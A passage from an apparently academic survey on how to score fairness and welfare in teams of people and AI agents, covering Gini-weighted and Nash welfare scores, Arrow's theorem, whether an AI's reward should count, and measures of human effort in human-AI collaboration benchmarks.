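Under the generalised Gini rule, the evaluator chooses those weights. The evaluator sorts the members from worst-off to best-off, multiplies each outcome by the weight for that rank, and adds up the results. The weights sum to 1 and never increase from one rank to the next. With weights of 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, design 3 scores 51.7, ahead of design 1 with 46.7 and design 2 with 45. Multiplying the total by the equality index is one version of this rule.

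The generalised Gini rule weights each member's outcome only by rank. As long as person B is last, raising B from 10 to 20 counts as much as raising B from 30 to 40. Under Nash welfare, the first change doubles the team's score and the second raises it by only a third. The generalised Gini rule therefore suits an evaluator who thinks the worst-off member deserves priority but doesn't trust measurements of how far anyone's outcome is from zero.

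Small differences between formulas matter in small teams. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* divides by n − 1 instead of n when computing the Gini coefficient, so its equality index falls to 0 when one agent has everything. In a team of one person and one AI agent, however, multiplying that index by the total gives exactly twice the lower outcome. The score then ranks outcomes exactly as the worst-member score does, and a gain for the better-off member does not raise it. With the usual formula, the result is 1.5 times the lower outcome plus half the higher one. One person with one AI is the most common team in the research, so an evaluator should say which formula they used.

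Another approach is to add the two parts instead of multiplying them. Kumar and Yeoh use the general form (1 − β) × total + β × fairness, where β sets the importance of fairness. If the fairness term is the equality index, the winning design can depend on the units. With β = 0.8 and outcomes on a scale from 0 to 1, design 2 wins. With the same outcomes on a scale from 0 to 100, design 1 wins, because the total is a hundred times larger and the index hasn't changed. Multiplying avoids this, since a change of units scales every design's score by the same factor.

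### High equality with poor results

An equality index used alone can favour an outcome that is worse for everyone. Hall and colleagues give an example with two agents whose costs are either 1 and 2 or 3 and 3. Both agents are better off with the first pair, but the Gini coefficient is 1/6 for the first and 0 for the second, so the index ranks the second higher. Other common measures have the same flaw. Jain's index, which *FairDICE* (2025) defines as the square of the total divided by n times the sum of squares, equals 0.9 for the first pair and 1 for the second.

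Trained agents can also score high on equality while doing badly. In a two-agent version of Harvest, *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* reports an equality index of 0.99 for selfish agents and 0.96 for agents trained to care about both the other agent's reward and equality. The selfish pair collected 0.49 apples per step and the other pair 0.72. These figures imply that even the poorer agent in the second pair collected about 0.35 apples per step, compared with about 0.25 for each selfish agent. The selfish agents were equal because they stripped the map together, so their high equality is not evidence that they behaved well. The comparison used only one training seed.

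Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026) found this pattern on a larger scale in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*. Two copies of the same language model played ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, with penalties instead of rewards. Each received a penalty of 2 if both cooperated and 6 if both defected. If only one defected, the defector received 0 and the other player 10. The researchers multiplied every penalty by a factor between 0.01 and 1,000, which should make no difference to a player who cares only about the penalties.

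Across 12,000 games with six models, equality was high among pairs that mostly defected, lower when one player exploited the other, and high again among pairs that mostly cooperated. The two players finished with exactly equal scores in about 32% of games. Han and colleagues show that the gap between the players' scores depends only on how much more often one exploited the other, so two players who take turns exploiting each other also finish with equal scores.

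Changing the scale strongly affected some models. Grok 4.20 cooperated in 27% of its decisions at the smallest scale and in 91% when the original penalties were doubled. But the researchers found no association between scale and equality across all the games, so an evaluator tracking only equality could easily have missed a change like Grok's.

A fairness-weighted score handles the same game much better. If we subtract each penalty from 10 to get points, the results for one round are:

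| Round | Points | Equality index | Sum | Total × equality index | Nash welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 8, 8 | 1 | 16 | 16 | 64 |
| Both defect | 4, 4 | 1 | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| One exploits the other | 10, 0 | 0.5 | 10 | 5 | 0 |

The equality index gives the first two rows the same score, and the sum again ranks exploitation above mutual defection. Both fairness-weighted scores rank cooperation first and exploitation last.

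### Repairing Nash welfare for zero and negative outcomes

Nash welfare is very sensitive near zero. If person B had 1 point under design 1 instead of 10, the product would fall from 72,000 to 7,200, and with 0.1 points it would fall to 720. No questionnaire could reliably detect the difference between 1 point and 0.1, yet that difference changes the team's score tenfold. With α below 1, outcomes of exactly zero cause no problems, but negative ones still do.

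A common fix is to add a constant to every outcome. Xu and colleagues do this in their training objective to keep every value positive, but which design scores higher can depend on the size of the constant. Suppose a person and an AI agent get 30 and −4 points under one design, and 10 and 8 under another.

| Constant added | Product for 30 and −4 | Product for 10 and 8 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 35 × 1 = 35 | 15 × 13 = **195** |
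| 50 | 80 × 46 = **3,680** | 60 × 58 = 3,480 |

The ranking switches at a constant of 25. A large constant makes the proportional differences between members small, so the product ranks designs almost as the sum does. This is why adding 200 points to every outcome in the four-design example put design 1 ahead of design 3. In Xu and colleagues' theoretical method, small constants also increase the penalty for large learning steps, so a designer who wants fast learning has a reason to choose a large constant, which gives fairness less weight.

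*Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* tries another repair for a closely related formula, scoring gains and losses separately and then subtracting the losses. The repaired formula can favour putting the whole loss on one member, which is the opposite of its purpose. With equal weights and a setting equivalent to α = 0.5, a loss of 10 for each of two members scores −10, but a loss of 20 for one and nothing for the other scores −5.

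Hall and colleagues avoid an arbitrary constant by multiplying the members' gains over a benchmark, a fixed situation that every available outcome improves on. For households selling solar power to a grid, the benchmark can be selling none. A mixed team could use what each member would get without the team as its benchmark, but a design that leaves someone below that level has no valid score.

This choice also affects who benefits. Suppose person A would get 65 points without the team, and the other two members would get nothing. Designs 2 and 4 are then ruled out because they leave A with less than 65. The product of the gains is 25 × 10 × 80 = 20,000 under design 1 and 5 × 40 × 60 = 12,000 under design 3, so design 1 now wins. That may be reasonable if the members are bargaining and A could walk away. But if the aim was to protect whoever does worst, A's ability to walk away is a poor reason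 to leave person B with 10 points.

The generalised Gini rule needs no such repair, because adding the same constant to every outcome raises every design's score by the same amount. The total multiplied by the equality index also works with negative outcomes if the evaluator rewrites it as the total minus 1/n times the sum of the gaps between members. For the person and the agent above, this gives 26 − 34/2 = 9 for the first design and 18 − 2/2 = 17 for the second. The rewritten formula also works when the total is near zero, because it no longer divides by the total. By contrast, *Voluntary Collusion with Secret Tools in Competing LLM Agents* had to leave a few games out of one check because their totals were too small to give a stable Gini coefficient.

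### A leaderboard that multiplies efficiency by equality

*Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025) used a fairness-weighted score to test 20 language models as managers. In each of 63 simulations, a model handed out 50 questions, one at a time, to 12 smaller language models of varying ability. A correct answer earned 1 point, and longer answers cost more. The score was the return on investment (points earned divided by cost) multiplied by one minus the Gini coefficient of the number of questions each smaller model got.

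The researchers compared the models with simple rules for handing out tasks. These are some of the results:

| Who or what assigned the tasks | Equality index | Return on investment | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule: choose whoever has had the fewest tasks | 0.959 | 38.9 | 36.5 |
| Rule: choose among the most efficient recipients | 0.250 | 122.2 | 31.2 |
| DeepSeek-V3-0324, the best model | 0.594 | 53.9 | 30.1 |
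| Random choice | 0.817 | 33.8 | 27.6 |
| GPT-5-High, the lowest-scoring model | 0.415 | 44.3 | 18.0 |

The first two rules beat every model, and random choice beat 15 of the 20. Shi and colleagues conclude that most models put efficiency first at the cost of severe inequality, but even the best model's return, 69, was far below the efficiency rule's. Many models were much less equal than random choice without being especially efficient. Part of the reason may be that models ranked highly for general ability tended to trust the recipients' initial ratings over their actual results. The models date from 2025 and saw only the three most recent turns of each simulation, so newer ones with more context might do better.

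The researchers chose multiplication so that no allocator could score well by pursuing one goal and neglecting the other, but this doesn't always work. The efficiency rule beat all 20 models with an equality index of 0.25, the value that would result if three of the 12 recipients shared all the tasks equally and the other nine got none. In a product, doubling efficiency makes up for halving equality, however low equality already is. An evaluator who finds some divisions unacceptable therefore also needs a minimum for equality.

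When the instructions threatened penalties for inequality, the equality index of the ten models tested rose by 0.08 on average, and the return on investment fell by about 6. Limiting DeepSeek-V3 to one-sentence explanations lowered its equality index from 0.59 to 0.45.

This score measures efficiency by correct answers but equality by the number of tasks, so a manager can raise the equality index by giving questions to recipients that will get them wrong. Counting tasks as a benefit may make sense if each one represents paid work. In an office where everyone's salary is fixed, an extra task is more likely to be a burden.

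### Equal shares of what?

A team can share rewards equally while dividing the work very unequally. *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* therefore calculates one equality index for apples and another for cleaning in a two-agent version of the game Clean Up. Agents averse to unequal rewards shared the apples fairly evenly, but in seven of ten training runs only one of them cleaned regularly. Their rewards became more equal mainly because the agent that didn't clean left some apples for the other. With the paper's method, which combines concern for the other agent's reward with concern for equality, both agents cleaned regularly in nine of ten runs.

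Equalising effort makes sense for two people with similar jobs, but not for a person and an AI agent. The agent may be able to check a thousand invoices overnight without getting tired, and making the person check a thousand too would help nobody. It usually works better to compare member outcomes, which are reward minus effort. If two people each get a reward of 60 but one spends 10 points of effort and the other 40, their outcomes are 50 and 20. The equality index is 1 for their rewards but 0.79 for their outcomes.

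Some people would also reject equal outcomes and say that members should gain in proportion to what they contribute. Nash welfare can represent this view if the evaluator raises each member's outcome to a power that reflects their contribution before multiplying the outcomes together. Suppose two people divide 90 points, and the one who gets x contributed twice as much as the one who gets y. The ordinary product x × y is highest when each gets 45, but the weighted product x² × y is highest when the larger contributor gets 60 and the other gets 30. Hall and colleagues mention the same result for investors, who each gain the same amount per unit invested if the powers match their investments.

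Contribution is hard to measure. A count of useful actions would undervalue a pilot who only monitors the AI, and it would give the AI a larger share each time the firm moved more of the work to it. The person's smaller share would then look fair under any design that left them little to do, even if they had wanted to do more. An evaluator comparing designs should set the contribution weights before looking at how each design divides the work.

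## Whether members' outcomes can be compared, and whether the AI's reward counts

An evaluator who adds person A's 90 points to the AI agent's 80 assumes that a point is worth the same to both. An evaluator who calls person B the worst-off member assumes that B, with 10 points, is worse off than the agent with 80. Economists have long doubted that anyone can make such comparisons even between two people. *The Possibility of Social Choice* (Sen, 1999) quotes Lionel Robbins, who wrote in 1938 that "every mind is inscrutable to every other mind". If Robbins was right, an evaluator can know how each member ranks the designs but not whether one member is better off than another.

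### What rankings alone can settle

In the four-design example, person A ranks the designs 1, 3, 4, 2 from best to worst, and the AI agent's rewards give the same order. Person B ranks them 2, 3, 4, 1. If the three members vote on each pair of designs, design 1 beats every other design by two votes to one. It wins even though B ranks it last, because the agent's vote breaks the tie between A and B.

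Voting can also fail to produce a winner. Suppose three members rank three designs from best to worst. The first ranks them X, Y, Z, the second Y, Z, X and the third Z, X, Y. A majority then prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X.

The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that the trouble is not confined to majority voting. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) explains, he asked for a rule that turns the members' rankings into a team ranking and meets these conditions:

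1. It works for every possible combination of rankings and never produces a cycle.
2. If every member prefers one design to another, so does the team (the weak Pareto condition).
3. The team's ranking of two designs depends only on how the members rank those two (independence of irrelevant alternatives).
4. No member is a dictator, whose preferences the team's ranking always follows.

With three or more designs to choose from, no rule meets them all.

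Independence is the condition that people most often want to give up. The Borda count violates it. With four designs, it gives four points for a first place, three for a second, two for a third and one for a last. Designs 1 and 3 tie with 9 points each. If person B comes to dislike design 4 more than design 1, design 1 moves up a place on B's list and wins by 10 points to 9, although nobody has changed how they rank designs 1 and 3 against each other. B could also make design 3 win by pretending to like it best.

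The Borda count is still reasonable as the best guess of a utilitarian who has only rankings, which is how Roberts (2006) describes it in *Social Choice Theory and the Informational Basis Approach*. Without more information, the gap between two neighbouring places on one member's list is as likely to be larger as smaller than the gap on another's.

### Why exact numbers are not enough

Replacing the rankings with exact numbers doesn't help if each member's scale is separate. Sen proved this in 1970, and Blackorby and Bossert (2004) explain it briefly in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*. The unit and zero of a separate scale are arbitrary, so we can multiply a member's numbers by any positive factor and add any constant without changing what they mean. This can turn any two numbers into any other two in the same order. For example, person A's 90 and 70 under designs 1 and 3 could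 be rewritten as 1 and 0, or as 1,000 and 999.

We can't tell whether the 20-point gap is large for A without comparing it to a gap involving a third design, which the independence condition rules out. We can then use only the order of the two designs, so Arrow's theorem applies again.

The impossibility disappears if members' outcomes can be compared. Sen reports that it is enough to know who is worse off than whom, without knowing by how much. Which score to use then depends largely on which comparisons the evaluator can defend.

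### Four kinds of comparison

Roberts, d'Aspremont and Gevers worked out these answers between 1977 and 1980. In *Welfare and Cost Aggregation for Multi-Agent Control* (2025), Shilov, Elokda and colleagues restate them for engineers who design systems that serve many users. They keep the Pareto condition and independence, which now applies to the members' numbers instead of their rankings. They also consider anonymity, which means that it makes no difference which member has which outcome.

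| What the evaluator can compare | Example | Score that follows | Extra conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels only | "B had a harder week than A" | Worst-member score | Anonymity, and an equity condition that favours the worse-off |
| Gains and losses only | "The new rota saves A twice the effort it costs B" | Weighted sum | Anonymity, if the weights are to be equal |
| Nothing between members | "The new rota helped A twice as much as the new software did" | Nash product of gains over a fixed reference outcome | A weaker form of independence, and a reference that is worse for everyone than any design on offer |
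| Both levels and gains | "B is worse off than A, and the rota would give B 10 points and cost A 5" | The average, adjusted for the gaps between members | A decision about how much the gaps matter |

Joint task success isn't in the table because it fails the Pareto condition. It ranks design 4 above design 3, although every member does better under design 3. Anyone who uses it can avoid comparing members' outcomes, but has to accept that it can favor a design that is worse for every member.

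#### Levels only

If the evaluator can compare only levels, squaring every member's outcome or taking its square root makes no meaningful difference. The worst-off member is still the worst-off. But these changes can alter which design has the highest sum. In the earlier example, taking square roots changed it from design 1 to design 3.

The equity condition is necessary because the other conditions would also allow the evaluator to judge every team by its best-off or middle member. A condition like Hammond's, which gives priority to the worse-off of two members, rules out both options. Hall and colleagues note that, of all the ranks the evaluator could use, only the lowest satisfies this condition.

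#### Gains and losses only

Some people give high ratings to everything. If person A's ratings are always 20 points too high, the sum rises by 20 for every design and the ranking stays the same. But the worst-member score could easily end up using the wrong person's rating. The sum is therefore the natural choice when an evaluator trusts the changes in people's ratings but not the levels.

Knowing which gains or losses are larger isn't always enough to compare two designs. When we move from design 3 to design 1, person A and the agent each gain 20 points and person B loses 30. If we knew only that B's loss was larger than either gain, we couldn't tell whether the two gains together outweighed it.

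Roberts proves that if an evaluator has only a ranking of members' gains and losses between two designs, the one rule that works in every case is to add two members' outcomes and ignore everyone else's. This would be absurd in a large society, but in a team of one person and one AI, the most common kind in the research, it is the ordinary sum. The evaluator of such a team needs to know only whether one member gains more than the other loses.

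#### Separate scales

Hall and colleagues explain that when members' outcomes are on separate scales, the only continuous rules that fully satisfy independence are dictatorships. To avoid a dictatorship, the evaluator has to relax independence by letting one extra outcome, the reference, influence every comparison.

Shilov and colleagues use irrigation as an example. A regulator divides water among farms but can't tell how much each farmer gains from a litre, because that depends on the crop, the soil and the rain. Gains are measured relative to receiving no water. Suppose two farmers gain q₁ and q₂ per unit of water, and the first holds three times as many water rights as the second. The regulator maximises (q₁x₁)³ × (q₂x₂), where x₁ and x₂ are the amounts of water. This equals q₁³q₂ × x₁³x₂, and the first factor is the same however the regulator divides the water. If there are 80 units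 to divide, the first farmer therefore gets 60 and the second gets 20, whatever q₁ and q₂ are. Many places already share water in proportion to rights.

The exponent 3 breaks anonymity on purpose, since the farmers don't have equal claims. Anonymity is also questionable in a mixed team. Under design 1, it implies the outcome would be just as good if person B had the agent's 80 points and the agent had B's 10. An evaluator can reasonably accept anonymity between the two people and reject it between a person and an agent.

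#### Levels and gains together

An evaluator who can compare both has more scores to choose from. One option is a weighted average of the worst member's score, with weight γ between 0 and 1, and the team's average score, with weight 1 − γ. In the four-design example, design 1 wins if γ is below 0.1, design 3 wins if it is between 0.1 and 0.7, and design 2 wins if it is above 0.7. Another option is the total multiplied by the equality index, at least in the form that subtracts the gaps between members from the total.

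Even with full comparability, the scores available are limited in a way many evaluators would find awkward. Suppose an evaluator thinks a team with outcomes of 10 and 10 is exactly as good as one with 8 and 14. Roberts shows that the evaluator must then also judge 10 and 10 to be exactly as good as 9 and 12, where the distances from 10 are half as large, and as 6 and 18, where they are twice as large. Someone who hardly minds small differences in workload but objects strongly to large ones can't use any of these scores.

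To express that view, the evaluator needs a reference point outside the team, such as a meaningful zero. The alpha-fair scores from the previous section depend on such a reference point. Blackorby and Bossert's theorem leads to scores of that type, for α below 1, when zero is meaningful and everyone's outcomes are measured in the same unit.

Mixing people's outcomes and an AI agent's reward in one score can also make the verdict depend on a member the choice doesn't affect. Suppose a new rota would change two people's outcomes from 10 and 60 to 20 and 40, while the AI agent's reward stays the same. If that reward is 0, the total multiplied by the equality index rises from 30 to about 33, so the firm should adopt the rota. If the reward is 100, the score falls from 110 to about 107, so the firm should reject it. The sum avoids this problem, and so does Nash welfare when every outcome is positive.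 Blackorby and Bossert report that, with three or more members, an evaluator who rules out this dependence and accepts a few other standard conditions has to use either the sum or leximin.

#### Choosing the kind of comparison

The measurements don't always determine which row of the table applies. Shilov and colleagues describe 40 long-distance and 40 short-distance drivers who share the last part of a journey, which has a faster road and a slower one. Everyone's delay is measured in minutes.

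If only gains count, it doesn't matter who gets the fast road. If levels count too, the long-distance drivers have a claim to it, because they have already lost time on the first part of the journey. But they may have accepted a long commute in exchange for a larger house, and then their delays may not be comparable with other drivers' delays. In that case the planner could use the product, with today's traffic as the reference. All three positions are defensible, and measuring travel times more accurately would not help anyone choose between them.

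### Rescaling the AI's reward

To test how much a verdict depends on comparing a person's outcomes with an AI's, the evaluator can multiply one member's outcomes by a positive constant and check whether the same design still wins.

This is a realistic worry with an AI agent. If a designer multiplies all of an agent's rewards by 0.4, the behaviour that earns the most reward stays the same, although the agent may learn it more or less easily. Rewards of 80 and 32 can therefore describe the same agent equally well. Here is what happens to the four-design example:

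| AI agent's reward | Rewards under designs 1 to 4 | Highest sum | Highest worst-member score | Highest Nash welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As recorded | 80, 45, 60, 50 | Design 1 (180) | Design 2 (45) | Design 3 |
| Multiplied by 0.4 | 32, 18, 24, 20 | Design 3 (134) | Design 3 (24) | Design 3 |
| Multiplied by 0.1 | 8, 4.5, 6, 5 | Design 3 (116) | Design 1 (8) | Design 3 |
| Left out | none | Design 3 (110) | Design 2 (45) | Design 3 |

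Design 1 has the highest sum unless the factor drops below 0.5, which makes the agent's points worth less than half as much as a person's. This is because design 1 gives the agent 20 more points than design 3 does, but gives the two people 10 fewer in total. As the factor shrinks, the sum approaches the result of leaving the agent out.

Shrinking the agent's reward to reduce its influence has the opposite effect under the worst-member score. At a factor of 0.1, the agent is the worst-off member under every design, so the highest score goes to the design that gives the agent the most. That is design 1, which is the worst for person B.

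Nash welfare passes the test because the factor multiplies every design's product equally. But doubling the agent's reward still offsets halving a person's outcome, whatever the reward represents, so Nash welfare isn't neutral between people and agents.

The product also depends on how many agents the evaluator counts. Suppose the firm replaces the agent with four identical copies, each earning the rewards in the first row. The product is then about 36.9 billion for design 1 and 36.3 billion for design 3, so design 1 wins. Exponents can reflect how many individuals each agent represents, as Hall and colleagues mention. Giving each copy an exponent of one quarter would restore the original result.

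A related test is to shift one member's outcomes by a constant. If we subtract 30 points from the agent's outcome under every design, design 1 still has the highest sum, but design 3 replaces design 2 as the best by the worst-member score. The Nash welfare ranking is sure to stay the same only if the agent's reference outcome shifts by the same amount. If we try to avoid these problems by dividing each member's outcomes by their range across the designs, adding a new design can change the ranking of the old ones.

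### How exact the comparison has to be

Sen argues that people often overestimate how much precision they need. We can be confident that Nero gained less from the burning of Rome than all the other Romans lost, even if we can't put everyone's feelings on one scale. The same approach works for a mixed team. If an evaluator is sure only that one of the agent's points is worth between 0 and 0.4 of a person's, design 3 has the highest sum throughout that range. If the range is 0.2 to 0.8, designs 1 and 3 can't be ranked, but design 3 still beats designs 2 and 4.

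Comparisons between the two people can be even less precise. If we leave the agent out, design 3 has the highest sum as long as one point for person B is worth between two thirds of a point and five points for person A.

Robbins's doubts about comparing minds are also less serious for people than for AI agents. Sen cites the philosopher Donald Davidson, who argued that we can hardly understand other people's feelings without comparing them with our own. Two analysts can describe a bad day to each other and largely agree about what was bad. We can read an AI agent's reward exactly, but we know far less about what, if anything, it is like to receive it.

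Sen also questions comparing people's satisfaction, because those who have been badly off for a long time may learn to take pleasure in small things, which can hide how little they have. A clerk who has spent a year correcting an AI's mistakes might rate an exhausting week as normal. Sen prefers to compare what people are able to do and be, and Rawls compared resources such as income. For a team, an evaluator could compare free evenings or control over one's own work. Such measures make people easier to compare, but they have no obvious meaning for software.

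In practice, evaluators often use a stand-in, such as the number of corrections instead of the effort they took. Hall and colleagues work out when this still gives the right ranking. If only the number of corrections varies, adding up the counts works when each additional correction takes the same effort from everyone, even if people start from different levels. The Nash product works even if the stand-in exaggerates one person's gains over the reference and understates another's, as long as each person's gains are scaled by a constant factor.

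### Counting only the people

All these theorems start from a fixed list of members, so they can't be used to decide who belongs on it. Blackorby and Bossert restrict their list to human beings but note that an evaluator could also include the interests of sentient animals.

For many mixed teams, deciding whether the AI's reward counts matters more than choosing a score. If only the person counts in a team of one person and one AI, the sum, the worst-member score and Nash welfare all equal the person's outcome, so the choice among them makes no difference. The person also becomes a dictator in Arrow's sense, which seems acceptable if the AI has no interests.

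The best argument for counting only people is that a designer chose the agent's reward as a means to an end. If the designer doubles that reward and nobody's life changes, nothing good has happened, so the score should not rise. Assistance games build this idea into the agent. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and colleagues introduced them in 2016 under the name cooperative inverse reinforcement learning. In these games, the person and the AI receive the same reward, which reflects what the person wants. Only the person knows it at first, and the AI has to learn it from what the person does.

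Counting the AI's reward in such a team would count the person twice. This is harmless with one person, because doubling every outcome doesn't change the ranking, but it can be unfair with two. Suppose the agent in the four-design example shares person A's reward. The two people's outcomes add up to 100 for design 1 and 110 for design 3. Adding the agent's reward counts A's outcome twice and changes the sums to 190 and 180, so design 1 now ranks above design 3, even though it is worse for person B.

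To apply this view, an evaluator has to find out what the reward stands for. Sometimes it includes a real cost to the firm, such as its computing bill, or a real benefit to a customer. Those belong in the score as the firm's or the customer's outcomes, not the AI's. It would also help to ask the designer whether the numbers were based on anything people said they wanted or were chosen because they were convenient for training.

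### Counting every agent

Benchmarks for multi-agent learning usually count all agents equally. This is easy to justify in games such as Clean Up, because an apple is worth the same to every agent. A score that left out some agents could reward a team for exploiting them.

There are still two good reasons to count the agents' rewards when the team includes people. First, an agent may act for someone who isn't present. If a traveller's booking agent negotiates with an airline clerk, the agent's low reward may mean that the traveller got a bad seat. Second, an agent that keeps learning will respond to its reward, as the selfish agents in Clean Up did when they neglected the river. A design that gives an agent almost nothing for an essential job may work well at first, then fail as the agent learns to neglect that job.

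These reasons justify looking at the agent's reward, but they don't show that it should have the same weight as a person's well-being. In the first case, the traveller's own outcome is what matters, and the evaluator could ask the traveller about it. In the second, the reward is useful as a forecast of whether the agent will abandon the job, and the evaluator can test that forecast by letting the agent keep learning.

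Many AI agents based on language models don't learn while they work and receive no reward for the task. An evaluator who wants to include such an agent has to make up a reward value for it, and the rescaling test shows how easily that value could determine the result.

### Counting an AI that has interests of its own

Another argument for including the AI is that it might have welfare, meaning that things can go well or badly for it in a morally important sense. According to *AI Wellbeing* (2025), language agents may have welfare because they have beliefs and desires. These agents combine a language model with other software so that the model can pursue goals, and their behaviour is much closer in complexity to an adult human's than a self-driving car's is. A language model on its own is a weaker candidate, because its desires may not be stable enough for it to count as an agent.

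This argument depends on whether welfare requires subjective experience. *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), a survey of experts, lists reasons on both sides. If a life can go well in ways that don't involve pleasure or pain, for instance by satisfying desires, a system without experiences might still have welfare. The opposing view is that only experiences are good or bad in themselves, and that everything else matters through its effect on them. Several respondents firmly held this view, and one wrote that "welfare seems pretty tied to subjective experience in my book".

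*Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024) warns that people may overestimate a system's inner life because it behaves like a human, or underestimate it because it is built differently. A friendly chatbot is more likely to attract sympathy than a trading algorithm, but friendliness is weak evidence of an inner life. The paper therefore recommends assessing AI systems for signs of consciousness and robust agency, and preparing policies for treating them with an appropriate level of concern.

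Even if an AI has interests, its reward may be a poor measure of them. Designers use reward to shape behaviour during training, but the trained agent may want something else or nothing at all. If desires are what matter, the evaluator would need evidence such as whether the agent makes the same choices when the wording changes, whether it gives up something else to get what it seems to want, and whether those choices follow the reward. If experience is what matters, the evaluator would need evidence that the agent has experiences and that higher rewards go with better ones. Without such evidence, the evaluator can infer little about how the agent is doing from the 80 points in the table.

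The Nash product is hard to apply to an agent whose welfare is real but impossible to compare with a person's, though it might seem suited to that case. It requires a reference outcome that is worse for the agent than every design, and such an outcome is hard to identify. Switching the agent off is one candidate, but we don't know whether that would be bad for it.

An evaluator who is unsure whether the agent's points matter can weight them by the probability that they do. Suppose there is a 10% chance that they matter as much as a person's and a 90% chance that they don't matter at all. The expected weight is 0.1, and the sum picks design 3, as it does for any weight below 0.5. For the worst-member score, multiplying the agent's reward by 0.1 would make it the lowest, so it alone would determine the result. The evaluator should instead calculate that score once with the agent at full value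 and once without it, then average the two results with weights of 10% and 90%. In this example, design 2 scores highest in both calculations.

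## What the people in the team bear, and how they judge it

An evaluator who counts only the people still has to find out how they are doing. Joint task success leaves out their effort. The other three scores also leave it out if the evaluator records only what each person got from the work, which happens easily because bookings are simpler to record than tiredness. This omission matters because teams with equal results often differ in how much they demand of their members.

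### Equal results at very different cost

*From Task Success to Productive Success* compares the quality of a team's work with the effort behind it, using two sets of records. The first comes from Collaborative Gym, a platform where people worked with a language-model agent in a shared workspace to plan trips, analyse tables of data or write the literature review for a research paper. In 184 of these sessions, the team finished a product. The second comes from 42 sessions in which university students used GPT-5.1 to test a hypothesis about a large collection of chatbot conversations and present the result as a chart.

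A language model graded each product from 1 to 5 against written criteria. Its grades had a correlation of 0.68 with human grades for the first set and 0.74 for the second, a little below the 0.81 between two human graders. The researchers calculated interaction cost from the transcript:

cost = user's tokens + 0.5 × agent's tokens

Tokens are the word fragments that language models read and write. The user's tokens stand for the effort of writing messages, and the agent's tokens stand for the user's effort of reading them. Reading counts half as much because people read faster than they write. Corrections have no separate term because each one already makes the transcript longer.

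Among the travel plans with the highest grade, the cheapest session cost 854 and the most expensive 60,324, or 70.6 times as much.

The exact ratio should be read with some caution. If nearly all of the 60,324 came from the agent, it wrote about 120,000 tokens, as much text as a full-length novel, and the user surely skimmed most of it. The formula can also give the same score to different burdens. A user who writes 200 tokens and receives 1,000 scores 700, as does a user who writes 600 and receives 200. It also misses the effort of monitoring an AI that rarely sends a message, because tokens don't measure attention. However, the choice of formula matters less than these problems suggest. The researchers also tried counting only the user's tokens, only the number of turns, and several other weights for the agent's text. Each time, ranking sessions by quality relative to the user's burden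 gave a similar order, with correlations of 0.70 or higher.

More effort went with better results in some tasks and worse results in others:

| Task | Correlation between quality and cost |
|---|---|
| Reviewing earlier research | +0.55 |
| Planning a trip | +0.27 |
| Analysing tables | −0.13 |
| Testing a hypothesis and charting it | −0.48 |

A fixed penalty for long conversations would therefore be a mistake. In a literature review, a long session may mean that the person kept asking for improvements and got them. In the charting task, it more often meant that the person was stuck. Sometimes the effort is the purpose of the task. If an agent immediately gives a student the answer, the student spends very little effort but learns nothing.

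It also matters which member has to clear up misunderstandings. The researchers ranked sessions by quality minus cost, with both put on a common scale within each task, and compared the best quarter with the worst. In the best quarter, 44% of the agent's turns included a question to clarify or redirect the task, compared with 27% in the worst. But the agents asked about 1.8 questions per session in both groups. The percentage was higher in the best quarter because those sessions were shorter, and the ranking itself favours short sessions, so the difference is not a good reason to build agents that ask more questions.

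The users' corrections are better evidence. Users corrected a misunderstanding an average of 0.83 times per session in the worst quarter and 0.22 times in the best. That is nearly four times as often, although, judging by the published averages, the sessions were only about 1.7 times as long.

### Why ratings are no substitute

Asking people how a session went is much easier than analysing transcripts, but most of their ratings did not reliably reflect effort. If they did, sessions that took more effort should get lower ratings than others of equal quality. The researchers checked six rating questions and found this pattern reliably only for overall satisfaction in Collaborative Gym, where the correlation between effort and rating was −0.24. Ratings of the outcome's quality and of communication with the agent had no reliable relationship with effort.

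In the charting task, among charts of equal quality, students were more confident in the ones they had put more work into (a correlation of +0.41). A firm that chose among AI agents by asking its analysts how confident they felt in the results might well pick the agent that made them do the most work.

People can also misjudge how much time their work takes. The paper cites a 2025 experiment in which experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed the tools had made them 20% faster. Those tools are now old, but people may still misjudge the effect of newer tools that do save time.

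The results show that satisfaction, confidence and perceived quality can't replace one another as measures, and that two firms could reach opposite verdicts on the same agent by asking different questions. They don't prove that people can't report effort, because none of the six questions was directly about how hard the work had been.

### The person's share of the steps

An evaluator can also count how much of the work the person did. HAS-Bench, the set of tests that included the flight rebooking, reports what share of all the steps in a session the person took. It also reports a rescue rate, which is the share of tasks the agent failed alone but completed with a person as an equal partner. Wu and colleagues ran five language models from 2024 and 2025 on 397 tasks. These are some of the results:

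| Model and type of task | Success alone | Success with a person | Person's share of steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, research | 13% | 67% | 20% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, coding | 26% | 52% | 28% |
| GPT-4.1, airline bookings | 16% | 10% | 24% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, coding | 2% | 2% | 41% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, bargaining | 0% | 0% | 94% |

The research tasks in the first row had the highest rescue rate. GPT-4.1 failed 26 of the 30 alone, and the person's help rescued 17 of those 26 (65.4%). In the last two rows, the person took far more of the steps, but the help achieved nothing. Across all the results, a larger share of human steps was not associated with larger gains.

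The rescue rate leaves out tasks that the agent completed alone but the team failed when a person was involved. For GPT-4.1's airline bookings, the rate was 7.7%. The published percentages imply that the person's help rescued 2 of the 26 tasks the agent had failed alone, but that the team failed 4 of the 5 tasks the agent had completed alone. An evaluator who reports rescues should report these losses too.

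Wu and colleagues also used GPT-4.1 to test whether it helps, compared with the equal partnership, if the person volunteers information instead of waiting for a question. In coding, the change rescued 19 tasks and spoiled 6. In research, it rescued 8 and spoiled 7, a net gain of one task out of 30, even though the person took a larger share of the steps. In most of the spoiled tasks, the information came too early or distracted the agent.

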